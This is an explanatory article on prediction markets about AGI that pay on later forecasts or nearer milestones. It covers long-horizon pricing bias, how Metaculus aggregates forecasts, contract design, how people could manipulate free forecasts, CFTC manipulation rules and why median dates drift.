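# AGI markets that pay on later forecasts or nearer milestones

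## Why settle an AGI market on something other than AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can match people across most intellectual tasks, rather than in one narrow field such as chess or translation. Forecasts of when it will arrive range from a few years to many decades. A prediction market can pool such forecasts by letting people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. But a market on AGI pays nobody until AGI arrives or a distant deadline passes. Forecasters have therefore looked for ways to settle these markets sooner, mainly by using a later forecast of AGI or an intermediate result such as a test score. The fundamental question is still whether or when AGI arrives under a stated definition, but the payout depends on that later forecast or intermediate result.

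### What a price means

The standard contract pays $1 if a stated event happens by a stated date and nothing otherwise. Suppose "AGI by 2040" trades at 40 cents. Someone who puts the chance at 60% expects to get back 60 cents for every 40 spent, so they have a reason to buy. Someone who puts it at 20% can buy a No contract for 60 cents, which pays $1 if AGI hasn't arrived by then. Buying on either side moves the price until the two sides balance, and observers read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance.

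Treating the price as a probability is an approximation. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, recounts a dispute over it. Manski (2006) showed that if traders disagree and are indifferent to risk, the price puts only loose bounds on their average belief. If every trader has the same budget and stakes all of it on the side that looks better, a price of 40 cents means only that 40% of them put the chance above 40%, and their average belief could be anywhere from 16% to 64%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied that under a common model of risk aversion, the price equals the traders' average belief, weighted by how much money each has. Experience supports treating prices as probabilities, at least for elections. Berg and colleagues (2008) compared the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, with 964 polls over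 five US presidential races and found the market closer to the result 74% of the time.

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, take real money. On Manifold, users bet play money, which serves mainly to keep score. Manifold's *AGI When?* pays out based on the year when an AI system can pass a demanding Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a human.

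Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has no stakes. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, users enter their probabilities directly, and the platform scores them once the answer is known. Since users don't trade, there is no price, and Metaculus computes a crowd forecast instead. It ranks each person's most recent forecast from oldest to newest, gives the newer ones more weight, and takes the weighted median, the value with half the weight on either side. For a question about a date, each user supplies a probability distribution over dates, and the headline figure is the crowd's median date. The crowd forecast excludes bots by default.

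An example from the same FAQ shows how the crowd forecast can move even when nobody changes their mind. Alex forecasts 80% for five days. Bailey starts at 60%, Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, and Bailey withdraws after the third. The crowd forecast starts at 70%, drops to 60% when Cedar joins, and drops to 50% when Bailey leaves. Someone holding a contract that pays on the crowd forecast would make or lose money on these changes.

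### The cost of a long wait

Return to the trader who believes 60% and sees "AGI by 2040" at 40 cents. If she has to hold for the full fourteen years, she expects 60 cents at the end, a return of about 2.9% a year. A safe investment at 4% would turn the same 40 cents into 69. She thinks the price is wrong by twenty points and she still does better to leave it alone. If the price corrected within one year she could sell at 60 cents and make 50%. (AGI might arrive early and pay her sooner. The No buyer has no such hope, since "not by 2040" cannot come true before 2040.)

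If she can earn 4% a year elsewhere and would hold her shares until the market resolves, she should buy Yes only below about 35 cents, and No only when Yes is above about 77 cents. Between those prices she doesn't trade, so the price doesn't reflect what she knows about AI.

The wait also pushes prices towards 50%. Maresca sets out the argument, which comes from Antweiler (2012). Take a contract worth 20 cents. A trader who finds it at 18 cents ties up 18 cents to gain 2, a return of 11.1%. A trader who finds it at 22 cents and bets against it ties up 78 cents for the same gain, a return of about 2.5%. When money is tied up for years, 11.1% may be worth the trouble but 2.5% is not, so at low prices sellers drop out first and the price drifts up. The reverse happens at high prices. In a set of AGI contracts with different deadlines, this would make the early dates look too likely and the late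 dates too unlikely.

Page and Clemen (2013) found this pattern in more than 500,000 transactions across 1,787 markets on Intrade, a now-closed real-money exchange. Prices matched outcomes reasonably well near expiry. With more than 100 days to go, they were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points at prices of 20 and 80 cents, with unlikely events overpriced and likely ones underpriced. It is less certain how much of this error comes from tied-up money, because traders also know less about distant events.

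Maresca tried to separate the two with a simulation. Ten trading agents, all running on the language model GPT-5.2, bought and sold contracts on an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. Each agent saw 200 random draws from that probability, so the quality of information was the same whether the event was four days or two years away. In the two-year version, the agents could instead earn 8% safely or an expected 20% in a risky asset. The longer horizon added 0.72 percentage points to the average pricing error. Antweiler's theory, adapted to this set-up, had predicted about 6 points, enough for an event with a 5% chance to trade near 11 cents. The longer horizon reduced participation far more than accuracy, with agents holding 74.9% of their wealth in the short market at the end of trading and 16.9% in the long one.

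Then Maresca paid the agents interest on their positions, as Kalshi has done since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. This removed about 83% of the added error and raised holdings in the two-year market to 61.6% of wealth. Interest therefore seems to fix most of the problem for a two-year contract. The result is weaker evidence about AGI markets, because the agents were language models, each had good evidence about a fixed probability, and the AGI contract in the example lasts seven times as long.

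Interest helps the trader in the example. If the price stayed at 40 cents, 4% would bring her 1.6 cents a year, or about 22 cents over fourteen years. That would raise her expected total to about 82 cents, above the 69 cents from the safe investment. But many traders compare a bet with shares instead, and at the 10% a year that Maresca assumes for shares, 40 cents would grow on average to about $1.52 over the same period. The platforms also pay interest on a position's current value, so a trader who puts in $500 and sees the price halve earns interest on only $250. Even with interest, the simulated two-year markets still had a wider gap between buying and selling prices than the short ones.

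An economic adviser to PlayMoney, a play-money platform, was more pessimistic in *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*. Interactive Brokers, a brokerage that lists event contracts, paid interest at the US federal funds rate less half a percentage point, but the adviser estimated a trader would still need an edge of about 20% over ten years. The half point compounds to only about 5% over that time, so the estimate must assume the trader could earn well above the federal funds rate elsewhere. The same post describes a Kalshi market due to settle in 2030 with only a few thousand in volume and standing orders, too thin for a serious trader.

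Paying traders interest doesn't shorten the wait for an answer, either. Someone who trades AGI contracts for fourteen years learns whether their method was any good only once, at the end.

### Defining AGI, and collecting afterwards

Even if patient traders did turn up, they would still have to agree on what they were betting on. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes how some people define AGI by test results, others by a system's inner workings and others by its economic effects. Metaculus has two well-known questions about when AGI will arrive, and each replaces the idea with a checklist. Metaculus conceded in an early version of the first, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, that AGI is "rather difficult to precisely define". It later retitled that question to ask about the first "weakly general"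 system. The second asks about the first "general" system, and its terms below come from a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a robust Winograd test, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 90% on average across the tasks of a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
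| Mathematics or code | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% at the first attempt on interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises |
| Acting | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

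Both questions require a single unified system. For the "weakly general" one, the system must be able to, for instance, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress in the game, so developers cannot simply combine four specialised programs. Either a demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developers that their system could do it settles that question. If people contest the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

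Although these terms are careful, a contract that settles on either checklist already settles on a stand-in for AGI. Every task on either list is fairly short, so a system might pass them all and still be unable to do an office worker's job for a month. Another system might do every desk job in the economy but fail the model car task.

The wording can also change over time. A play-money copy of the second question on Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, is meant to follow Metaculus' criteria but uses an older text, which also requires at least 75% on every task in the question-and-answer dataset. A long-running question may also never get an answer. Metaculus declined to settle a question on when a fusion reactor would reach ignition, because the terms had not defined "ignition" and researchers use the word in different ways.

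In a 2026 copy of its question list, Metaculus showed median dates of September 2027 for the "weakly general" system and November 2030 for the "general" one, each from more than 1,700 forecasters. But Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), which opened in January 2020, is not scheduled to close until 1 January 2200. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast that its author has not renewed for 10% of the question's lifetime. If that lifetime runs to the scheduled close, an unrenewed forecast can stay in the crowd's aggregate for eighteen years, although it counts for less as newer ones come in.

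The remaining difficulty is specific to AGI. A winning contract is worth something only if someone is there to pay it and money still buys things. Suppose the trader who puts the chance of AGI at 60% also thinks that in a third of the cases with AGI her winnings would be useless, because humanity has not survived or because goods have become too plentiful for money to matter. She then sees a 40% chance that AGI arrives and her winnings are useful, and a 40% chance of no AGI. Her savings would also be useless in the remaining cases, so if she would otherwise save the money, she can ignore those cases and treat the other two outcomes as equally likely. Leaving interest aside, a fair price for her is 50 cents, even though she thinks AGI is 60% likely. If she would otherwise spend the money now, she should pay no more than 40 cents.

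Some people instead think winnings could be worth more after AGI, because if the economy becomes vastly larger, a given share of the world's wealth may buy far more than it does today. Traders who expect this could buy from those who expect ruin. The price would then reflect disagreement about both the value of money after AGI and the date AGI arrives, and an outsider could not separate the two. In the extreme case, a correct buyer could not collect at all. The PlayMoney adviser recalls one such contract, a Manifold market that once gave AI a 30% chance of wiping out humanity before 2030.

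### Two ways to pay sooner

A forecast contract pays according to the value of a named forecast on a later day, the reading date. One version might pay $1 if Metaculus' median date for "general" AI, read a year from now, falls before 2030. Another might pay one cent for each percentage point that the crowd then gives to AGI by 2040. Under the second version, the trader who thinks 40% should be 60% gets her 50% return within a year if the crowd moves to 60% by then. No one has to rule on whether AGI exists, and she is paid while money still has value, unless AGI arrives before the reading date. But because her payment depends on the crowd's forecast, she can lose money even if she is right about AGI, or make money even if she is wrong. Much also depends on the contract's details, such as which forecast it names and whether it uses a single day's reading or an average over several days.

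A milestone contract pays if AI systems reach a nearer capability result by a stated date. For example, one could pay if the highest score on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, passes some threshold before 2027. Metaculus' question list includes a question on that score, and the median of 755 forecasters was 96.5%. The contract would settle within months of the list's date, on an event instead of an opinion about one. Several such contracts, ordered by difficulty or date, are meant to lead up to AGI, and traders learn at each milestone whether they were right. The link between the milestones and AGI is doubtful, because a system may reach the score while still far from AGI, and AGI could conceivably arrive without a system reaching the score first. A trader can therefore price every contract correctly and still know little about the date of AGI.

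## How is a contract on a later forecast written, and how can it be gamed?

In Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, a play-money market, users bet separately on many statements about the year. One statement, "Metaculus will predict AGI before 2030", is a contract on a later forecast. It pays if Metaculus' estimated date for AGI falls before 2030 at any point in 2026. On 24 December 2025 the estimate was May 2033, so it would have to move more than three years earlier within about twelve months for the contract to pay.

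The market's creator plans to settle the answers around 1 January 2027. In mid-June 2026 the twenty highest-priced answers all stood at 74% or more. This one wasn't among them, so if it was still open it traded below that. The Metaculus estimate was April 2033 in Longterm Wiki's late-February copy of the question page, and November 2030 in a 2026 copy of Metaculus' question list. Neither date would win the bet, though November 2030 misses by about ten months.

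### The terms

Such a contract has to name the exact question, because a platform may have several. Metaculus has two on AGI, and the May 2033 figure shows that the Manifold answer uses the one on the first "general" system. The crowd's date for a "weakly general" system was already well before 2030, so if the answer had used that question, the bet would have been won on the first day of the year.

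Whether a contract pays can also depend on which platform's forecast it uses. *Forecasting AGI*, a survey of AGI markets from February 2025, found that Manifold's users saw an even chance of AGI before 2028, while the even-odds date on Metaculus was the middle of 2030. A contract on "even odds of AGI before 2030" would therefore have paid if it used Manifold's forecast, but not if it used Metaculus's. Part of the gap came from different definitions of AGI.

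The contract must also specify which number from the forecast it uses. A crowd's distribution over dates gives both a median date and a probability for any given year. In an older copy of the "weakly general" question, Metaculus showed a 25% chance by September 2025, 50% by October 2026 and 75% by May 2029. A contract could be based on the median, October 2026, or on the chance of success by a fixed date.

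The median date and the probability of AGI by a fixed date can move by very different amounts. Suppose a crowd gives AGI a 47% chance by the end of 2029 and a 50% chance by the end of 2031, so its median is the end of 2031. If three more percentage points move to the years before 2030, the median becomes two years earlier. That would look like a large change of opinion in a headline, but a contract on the probability of AGI by the end of 2029 would gain three cents.

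The Manifold answer also has a threshold, so it pays all or nothing. The buyer gets nothing if the estimate moves from May 2033 to January 2030, but gets the whole payout if it moves one month further, to December 2029. Another answer in the same market has a sliding payout, so each percentage point changes what the buyer gets. It pays whatever probability the creator gives, at the end of 2026, to AI causing a catastrophe. That probability was 25% when the market began.

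If the estimate moves at random and is as likely to move earlier as later, a contract that pays if it reaches the threshold "at any point in 2026" is worth about twice as much as one that depends only on the estimate on 31 December. Once the estimate touches the threshold, it has an even chance of ending the year on either side, so only about half the paths that touch the threshold also finish past it. If the single-day contract is worth 15 cents, the any-time contract is worth about 30. AGI forecasts may not move this way. With the any-time contract, the buyer also collects if the crowd panics for an afternoon in March and the estimate recovers by the evening.

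Events before the reading date could also interrupt the contract. If AGI arrives first, a contract on the probability should presumably pay in full, and a contract on the median should use the actual date of arrival. The source question might also end without an answer. Metaculus administrators, who alone can resolve questions there, mark a question Ambiguous when they can't establish what happened and annul it when one of its assumptions turns out to be false. In both cases forecasting stops and nobody receives a score, so there would be no new forecast to settle a contract due six months later.

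A contract could then use the last forecast before the closure, switch to a replacement question or refund everyone. Each rule favours some traders: a refund helps those who were losing, and using the last forecast benefits anyone who heard about the closure early enough to move that forecast. The same choices arise if Metaculus rewords the question, as when it retitled its first AGI question, or if the platform shuts down.

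The Manifold terms don't cover any of this. The creator promises only to use their best judgement where something is unclear. They have already had to do so for another answer in the market, which pays if the AI company xAI sells shares to the public. After traders pointed to xAI's merger with SpaceX, the creator decided that a SpaceX share sale would count. That was a reasonable ruling, but it changed the bet for anyone who had meant to bet on xAI alone.

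### One person's opinion, or a poll's

A contract can also pay on what a named person later believes. Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published on 3 April 2025. In Manifold's *2025 SOTA LLM releases cause Kokotajlo to increase AGI timeline estimate?* (2025), traders bet on whether language models released later that year would make him expect AGI later than before.

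The market would settle as Yes only if Kokotajlo said publicly that those models had lengthened his timeline. It would settle as No if he said nothing, or if he expected a delay for some other reason, such as a war over Taiwan or a market crash. Conflicting statements would void the market. A Yes buyer therefore needed the models to disappoint Kokotajlo and needed him to say clearly that they were the reason his timeline had lengthened.

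Traders questioned the wording almost immediately. One couldn't tell whether an "increase" meant AGI would come later or sooner. Another recalled that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 after GPT-4.5's release, and had called the model a significant influence on the change but not its direct cause. The market's creator then ruled that "slightly influenced" would count but "just barely influenced" would not.

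When OpenAI released a coding model later in the year, Kokotajlo responded that his group's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and had since become "a bit longer still". One trader thought this met the terms, although Kokotajlo didn't give the models as the reason in the quoted sentence. The price was 90% in mid-December, with twenty traders. The creator had chosen to wait until the end of the year because a better model might change Kokotajlo's mind again.

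The creator had also invited Kokotajlo to comment under the market. One sentence from him could have decided how it resolved, and the terms didn't stop him or his friends from trading. His reputation offered some protection, since a well-known forecaster has more to lose than to gain by misstating his views for a few hundred units of play money, but this protection would be weaker with a lesser-known forecaster.

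Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* would pay according to its creator's own belief about whether an existing AI system could do so, if no clear test had settled the question in time. To address this conflict, the creator promised not to trade, but that is hard for others to check on a site where people trade under invented names.

Other creators use polls. In Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI*, users vote at the start of each year on whether AGI existed in the year before, and the first year to win a majority pays. This is meant to let the definition of AGI follow whatever people come to mean by it. The creator excludes results altered by bots or hackers and would consult the site's moderators about suspicious ones. The market also depends on the creator to run the poll, and a trader had to ask whether the 2024 poll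 was coming while the creator was on a break.

A second market uses monthly polls of Manifold users to measure the time between the arrival of AGI and the arrival of superintelligence. When the market opened, a third of respondents already thought weak AGI existed, and the trend pointed to a majority by February 2025. The polls didn't define AGI, so that share could rise because AI improved or because people began to use the term more loosely.

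Some contracts mention a forecasting platform without paying on a forecast. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves only after Metaculus declares that the "general" system described in its question exists. The contract's creator then personally judges whether that system deserves to be called AGI. Traders therefore wait as long as they would with a contract on AGI itself.

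### Protecting a bet with a free forecast

These contracts are sometimes called higher-order forecasts. The event itself is order zero. "AGI will arrive by 2040" is a first-order forecast, and "Metaculus will give AGI by 2040 at least 60% next year" is a second-order one. A third-order forecast would be about second-order forecasts, for instance how closely two of them will move together. Supporters compare higher-order forecasts to financial derivatives, whose value depends on the price of something else. They hope these contracts will show which forecasts are overconfident and make prices reflect news sooner.

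The usual objection is that a market on a forecast is easier to manipulate than a market on an event. A trader can do little to make AGI arrive by 2040, but can shift the Metaculus estimate by submitting forecasts there. This would also mislead people who rely on the estimate and have never heard of the contract.

How much one person can change the combined forecast depends partly on how recently they forecast. Under the formula Metaculus has published for favouring newer forecasts, a forecast's weight rises with *e*^√*n*, where *n* is its place in order from oldest to newest. With 1,900 forecasts, the newest has about 1.2% of the total weight, roughly 22 times an equal share, and the newest 60 together have about half.

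Suppose the crowd gives AGI before 2030 a 45% chance, and a trader wants to raise that to 50% so that the median falls before 2030 and the Manifold bet wins. Assume that Metaculus averages users' distributions with these weights. One forecast that puts all its probability before 2030 would raise the crowd's figure to about 45.6%. Nine such forecasts from nine accounts would raise it above 50%.

Metaculus could remove duplicate accounts if it noticed them, but nine friends with real accounts would have the same effect. Their influence fades as others update, roughly halving after sixty newer forecasts. They can restore it by renewing their own forecasts. They don't need to do this under the any-time contract, since the estimate has to cross the line only once.

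None of this costs the trader money, because Metaculus asks for no stake. A bad score could be many decades away, and it will never come if Metaculus annuls the question. A new account also has no reputation to protect, unlike one with a long track record. The trader can return to an honest forecast as soon as the contract has paid.

In a real-money market, someone who bought 2,000 of these contracts at 30 cents each would spend $600 and collect $2,000 if the estimate crossed the threshold. With a sliding payout, the same push from 45% to 50% would bring in $100. Sliding payouts remove much of the incentive to push the estimate when it is near the threshold, but they also give a small reward for pushes that would earn nothing under a threshold contract.

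Holders of No contracts can respond by entering late dates, and if the two groups are about equally motivated, their efforts may cancel out. The estimate would then partly reflect how much each group has staked, which is not what Metaculus readers want. An honest trader may also write a persuasive comment explaining why the crowd is wrong, and if the argument is good, both the contract and the estimate improve. Outsiders may find it hard to tell such a comment from a campaign to win a bet.

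Gaming the contract is mostly a theoretical worry on Manifold. Traders had exchanged only about 62,000 units of play money across the whole 2026 market by mid-June, so few people would have much reason to recruit nine others to help manipulate it.

### What the guards cost

Averaging the forecast over a month makes a brief push nearly useless. If a trader adds five points for one day out of thirty, the average rises by a sixth of a point. But averaging also shrinks the effect of real news that arrives late in the month. If a new model raises the crowd's forecast by twelve points with five days left, the average rises by only two. Since forecasting is free, the nine friends can also keep their forecasts current all month. Averaging gives other people longer to notice them, which may be its main benefit.

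The organiser could also hide the reading time by choosing one day from a three-month window and revealing it only afterwards. With a sliding payout, a push that lasts for a tenth of the window has a one-in-ten chance of covering the chosen day, so the expected gain is the same as under averaging. But luck matters more for honest traders, because one odd day could decide the whole payout. Somebody also has to keep the date secret and not trade on it, unless the organiser draws the day from a public lottery after the window has closed.

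A fixed panel keeps out new accounts. If ten named forecasters each give a probability and the contract settles on their median, one dishonest member can usually move it only as far as a neighbouring answer. But good panellists are expensive. In a discussion of *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, which compares the Metaculus crowd with a few selected forecasters, one commenter said skilled people cost $200 an hour. At that rate, ten people spending five hours each would cost $10,000 per reading, more than many thin markets could support. Some panellists would also leave over several years, and their replacements might hold different views for reasons unrelated to AI.

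Panel members can also manipulate the panel's forecast. For LIBOR, once the main benchmark for interest rates, a panel of banks estimated what they would have to pay to borrow, and the organisers discarded the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the rest. Traders at several of the banks held contracts that paid on the result, and they asked colleagues to skew the estimates in their favour. Regulators began to fine the banks in 2012. Those contracts were far larger than any on AGI, but the method was the same as the trader's on Metaculus.

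Position limits reduce what anyone can win by moving the forecast, without changing the forecast itself. If each trader may hold at most $500 of contracts, a group of friends has less reason to try to move it, but traders with the best information also have less reason to do their research. Limits work best where an exchange checks identities, since otherwise one person can hold several accounts. Even then, hundreds of small holders on the same side would all gain from moving the forecast in the same direction, and they wouldn't need to coordinate.

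A contract could instead pay on a forecast that newcomers can't easily move. Metaculus has described a version of its forecast that takes users' track records into account, which would greatly reduce the influence of the nine new accounts. But people build their records mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, and skill on those may not carry over to AGI. A contract could also pay on a market price, since a trader who pushes a price has to buy at bad prices and others can profit by correcting it. A market that pays on its own price has different problems.

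### The US rule on manipulation

All the contracts above use play money. There appears to be no real-money contract on a later AGI forecast, although an exchange may have listed one that drew little notice. A US exchange that wanted to offer one would have to satisfy the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates Kalshi and similar markets. Under eCFR's *§ 38.200 Core Principle 3*, a federal rule for exchanges, the exchange may list "only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation".

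The exchange decides first whether a contract meets that standard. It can certify a new contract itself or ask the Commission for approval, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. Another of the CFTC's 23 core principles requires limits on positions, or closer supervision of large ones, where needed to reduce the threat of manipulation. Under the guidance in the CFTC's *Economic Requirements Interpretative Statement*, an exchange listing a contract that pays in cash according to a published price should show that the price is reliable and not open to manipulation or distortion. An exchange would face much the same question about a forecast, although a forecast isn't exactly a price.

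Commission staff issued more specific advice on prediction markets in March 2026. They warned that contracts that settle on the action of one person or a small group, such as a referee's decision in a sports match, may carry a higher risk of manipulation, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. The Kokotajlo contract would have been an even clearer case, because he could have settled it with a post. The staff were more comfortable with outcomes that depend on many people's combined performance, which they said had often met the standard, according to the betting news site InGame.

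An exchange could argue that a crowd of 1,900 forecasters belongs in that safer group. A sceptical regulator could reply that the newest sixty forecasts carry half the weight, that anyone can join and that a false forecast carries no penalty. The regulator would have the better argument if the estimate had to cross the contract's threshold only once. A sliding payout on a month's average, with position limits and a source that gives new accounts little weight, would be easier to defend. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed changes to the agency's rules for event contracts in June, but the manipulation standard was still in force in early August.

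## Does the price follow AGI, or only opinion about AGI?

Suppose again that a contract pays one cent for each percentage point the Metaculus crowd gives to AGI by 2040 when asked a year from now. The crowd's forecast today is 40%. Traders are betting on other people's opinions, but if those opinions change in the right way, the price is also a good estimate of the chance of AGI by 2040.

### When the price estimates AGI

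Suppose the only news before the reading date will be the result of an AI lab's test of whether its new model can run a small business unaided. The crowd thinks success and failure are equally likely. People would put AGI by 2040 at 60% after a success and at 20% after a failure. The average of those two forecasts is 40%, the same as today's forecast.

This doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. By the ordinary rules of probability,

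P(AGI) = P(success) × P(AGI given success) + P(failure) × P(AGI given failure).

The left side is the crowd's forecast today. The right side is the expected later forecast, which is the sum of each possible later forecast multiplied by its chance. Other kinds of news would only add more terms to the sum. If *p*₀ is today's forecast and *p*₁ is the forecast on the reading date, then E[*p*₁] = *p*₀, where E is the expected value given what people know today. Statisticians call this the law of iterated expectations. A quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value is called a martingale.

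A trader with the same information and prior (the probabilities people held before seeing any evidence) as the crowd therefore expects the forecast contract to pay 40 cents. She expects the same from a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2040. Ignoring interest, both should trade at 40 cents, and the forecast contract pays out about thirteen years sooner.

The contract can also reward someone who knows more than the crowd. Suppose a trader has already seen the model pass its test and now puts AGI by 2040 at 60%. If she thinks the lab will publish the result before the reading date, she expects the crowd to reach 60% by then, so she will buy at any price below 60 cents. The price can therefore reach the better estimate while the crowd is still at 40%. But if she thinks the lab will keep the result secret for two years, she has no reason to buy, because she doesn't expect the crowd to move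 by the reading date.

A rational crowd's forecast can still move in a predictable direction. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who puts the danger from AI at 42% and has an 80% chance of moving up when the next big model appears. This is consistent if, say, the forecast would either rise to 50% or fall to 10%, because the likely small rise and the unlikely large fall cancel out on average.

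AGI forecasts could easily drift down in the same way. Suppose the crowd thinks AGI arrives at a constant rate of 10% a year. With fourteen years to go, the chance of AGI by the deadline is about 75.3%. After a year without AGI, it is 72.7%. There is roughly a 90% chance of that small fall and a 10% chance that AGI arrives during the year, which takes the forecast to 100%. The average is still 75.3%, so nobody can expect to profit by betting on the likely fall. This holds only if the contract pays in full when AGI arrives before the reading date. If the organiser refunds traders instead, the fair price drops to 72.7 cents.

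Real forecasters don't always update like this. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measured a forecast's movement as the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50%. For a rational forecaster, total movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty. Someone who goes from 30% to 70% and back has moved a lot without becoming more certain, and someone who does this often is probably overreacting.

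They applied the test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that the forecasts moved about 20% too much. After removing rapid changes that looked like trading noise, they found that sports prices on Betfair, a large betting exchange, moved by about the right amount.

Too much movement, by this measure, means that forecasts tend to drift back towards 50%. If the AGI crowd's forecasts did the same, a forecast of 30% would on average be slightly higher a year later, and a contract on it would be worth a little more than 30 cents. The drift might be smaller for a crowd's combined forecast than for its members' individual forecasts, because some of their overreactions would cancel out.

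### Why a median date drifts

All of this applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed date. But most people state their timelines as medians, according to *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* (2026). Rational forecasters can expect their median date to change on average, even if they have no reason to think they are wrong today.

Suppose the crowd gives a 60% chance that current methods lead to AGI between the start of 2027 and the start of 2031, with every date equally likely. Otherwise these methods stall and AGI comes between 2035 and 2055, again with every date equally likely. Because 50% is five-sixths of 60%, the median falls five-sixths of the way through the early period, at about 2030.3.

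By the reading date, the crowd learns whether the methods have stalled. The median becomes 2029 if they haven't and 2045 if they have. The expected median is therefore 0.6 × 2029 + 0.4 × 2045 = 2035.4, about five years later than today's. The chance of AGI before 2030 is 45% today and will become either 75% or zero, so its expected value is still 45%.

A contract with a threshold can go wrong in the other direction. Suppose it pays $1 if the median forecast for AGI on the reading date is before 2030. Today's forecast gives a 45% chance of AGI before 2030, so its median narrowly misses the threshold. But there is a 60% chance that the median will be 2029 on the reading date, so the contract is worth 60 cents. Someone who took that price as the chance of AGI before 2030 would overestimate it by 15 percentage points.

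De Castro and Galvao (2019) point out in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior* that the law of iterated expectations does not generally hold for quantiles. A quantile is a value with a given share of the probability below it, and the median is the 50% quantile. *Quantile Markov Decision Process* (2017) explains that today's quantile depends on all the possible later quantiles, not just the later values of the same one. In the example, today's median, 2030.3, is the 83rd percentile of the early case and comes before every date in the late case. The two later medians, 2029 and 2045, are not enough to calculate it.

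The median also drifts when the only news is that AGI hasn't arrived. At the earlier constant rate of 10% a year, the median arrival is 6.93 years from today and the mean is 10 years. There is about a 90.5% chance that AGI won't have arrived after one year. In that case the same forecast applies from a year later, so the median becomes 7.93 years from the original date. Otherwise AGI has arrived, on average about half a year in, and the actual date replaces the forecast. The expected median is therefore about 7.22 years. The mean becomes either 11 years or the actual date, and its expected value stays at 10.

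After five years, the expected median would be about 8.14 years from the original date. It keeps rising towards 10 because, once AGI has arrived, the median is the arrival date, and today's expected value of that date is the mean. AGI forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates, which makes the mean later than the median. A perfectly rational crowd would then expect its median to move later over time. A trader who bought, at a price equal to today's median, a contract that pays more for later medians would make money on average without knowing anything about AI.

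If there is any chance that AGI never arrives, the mean arrival date is infinite or undefined, as *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* points out. An organiser could avoid this by counting every date after 2100, including never, as 2100. If a crowd gave a 10% chance to never and otherwise expected AGI in 2040 on average, its mean would then be 2046. That mean would satisfy the law of iterated expectations, but it would depend heavily on the choice of 2100. The probability of AGI by a fixed date is simpler to use.

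### A limit on contracts that pay at any time

Manifold's any-time contract on the Metaculus median falling before 2030 is a bet that the crowd's probability of AGI by then will reach 50%. The chance of that happening has an upper limit.

Suppose the crowd's forecast is now 30%. A trader buys a contract with a sliding payout for 30 cents and plans to sell if the forecast ever reaches 50%. If the forecast is a martingale and the contract always trades at the forecast, she breaks even on average, so her average receipts are 30 cents. Let *h* be the chance that the forecast reaches 50%. She gets at least 50 cents if it does and at least zero if it doesn't, so her average receipts are at least 50*h* cents. Since 50*h* can't be more than 30, *h* can't be more than 60%.

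This is an application of Ville's inequality, under which a martingale that can't go below zero and is now at *p* has at most a *p*/*c* chance of ever reaching a higher level *c*. Carlsmith's rule of thumb is that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold, for example from 1% to 10%.

For a contract that runs until the end of 2029, the true chance of a payout could be very close to the limit. By then the crowd's probability of AGI before 2030 will have gone to either zero or 100%. If that probability starts at 30% and moves in small steps, it must pass through 50% to reach 100%, and the chance that it reaches 50% is exactly 60%. The any-time contract would then be worth 60 cents, and in half of the cases where it paid, AGI would not arrive before 2030.

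The chance of reaching 50% within a single year would usually be much lower. If the crowd's forecast started at 30%, stayed between 20% and 50% all year, and always ended at one or the other, it would reach 50% one time in three. The limit is also of little use when the forecast is already near the threshold. At 45%, the chance of reaching 50% could be as high as 90%.

The same reasoning limits repeated swings in opinion. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated the chance that a rational forecaster goes from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Each rise has at most a 2/3 chance and each fall at most a 7/8 chance, so the chance of ten round trips is less than half a percent. A trader who expects the AGI crowd to become excited and then gloomy every few months doesn't think the crowd is updating rationally.

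Buyers could have reasons to pay 75 cents for the any-time contract with the crowd at 30%, even though that price seems to offer sellers an easy profit. They might expect someone to push the forecast up, or think they can predict how the crowd will react to the next model. They might also disagree with the crowd about AGI. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI before 2030. If AGI arrives, the crowd's forecast must pass 50% on its way to 100%. The crowd's own view of how events could unfold implies that the forecast would also reach 50% in about 43% of the cases without AGI. Her chance of collecting is therefore 60% plus 43% of the remaining 40%, or about 77%, so she would still buy at 75 cents.

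### A trader who disagrees with the crowd

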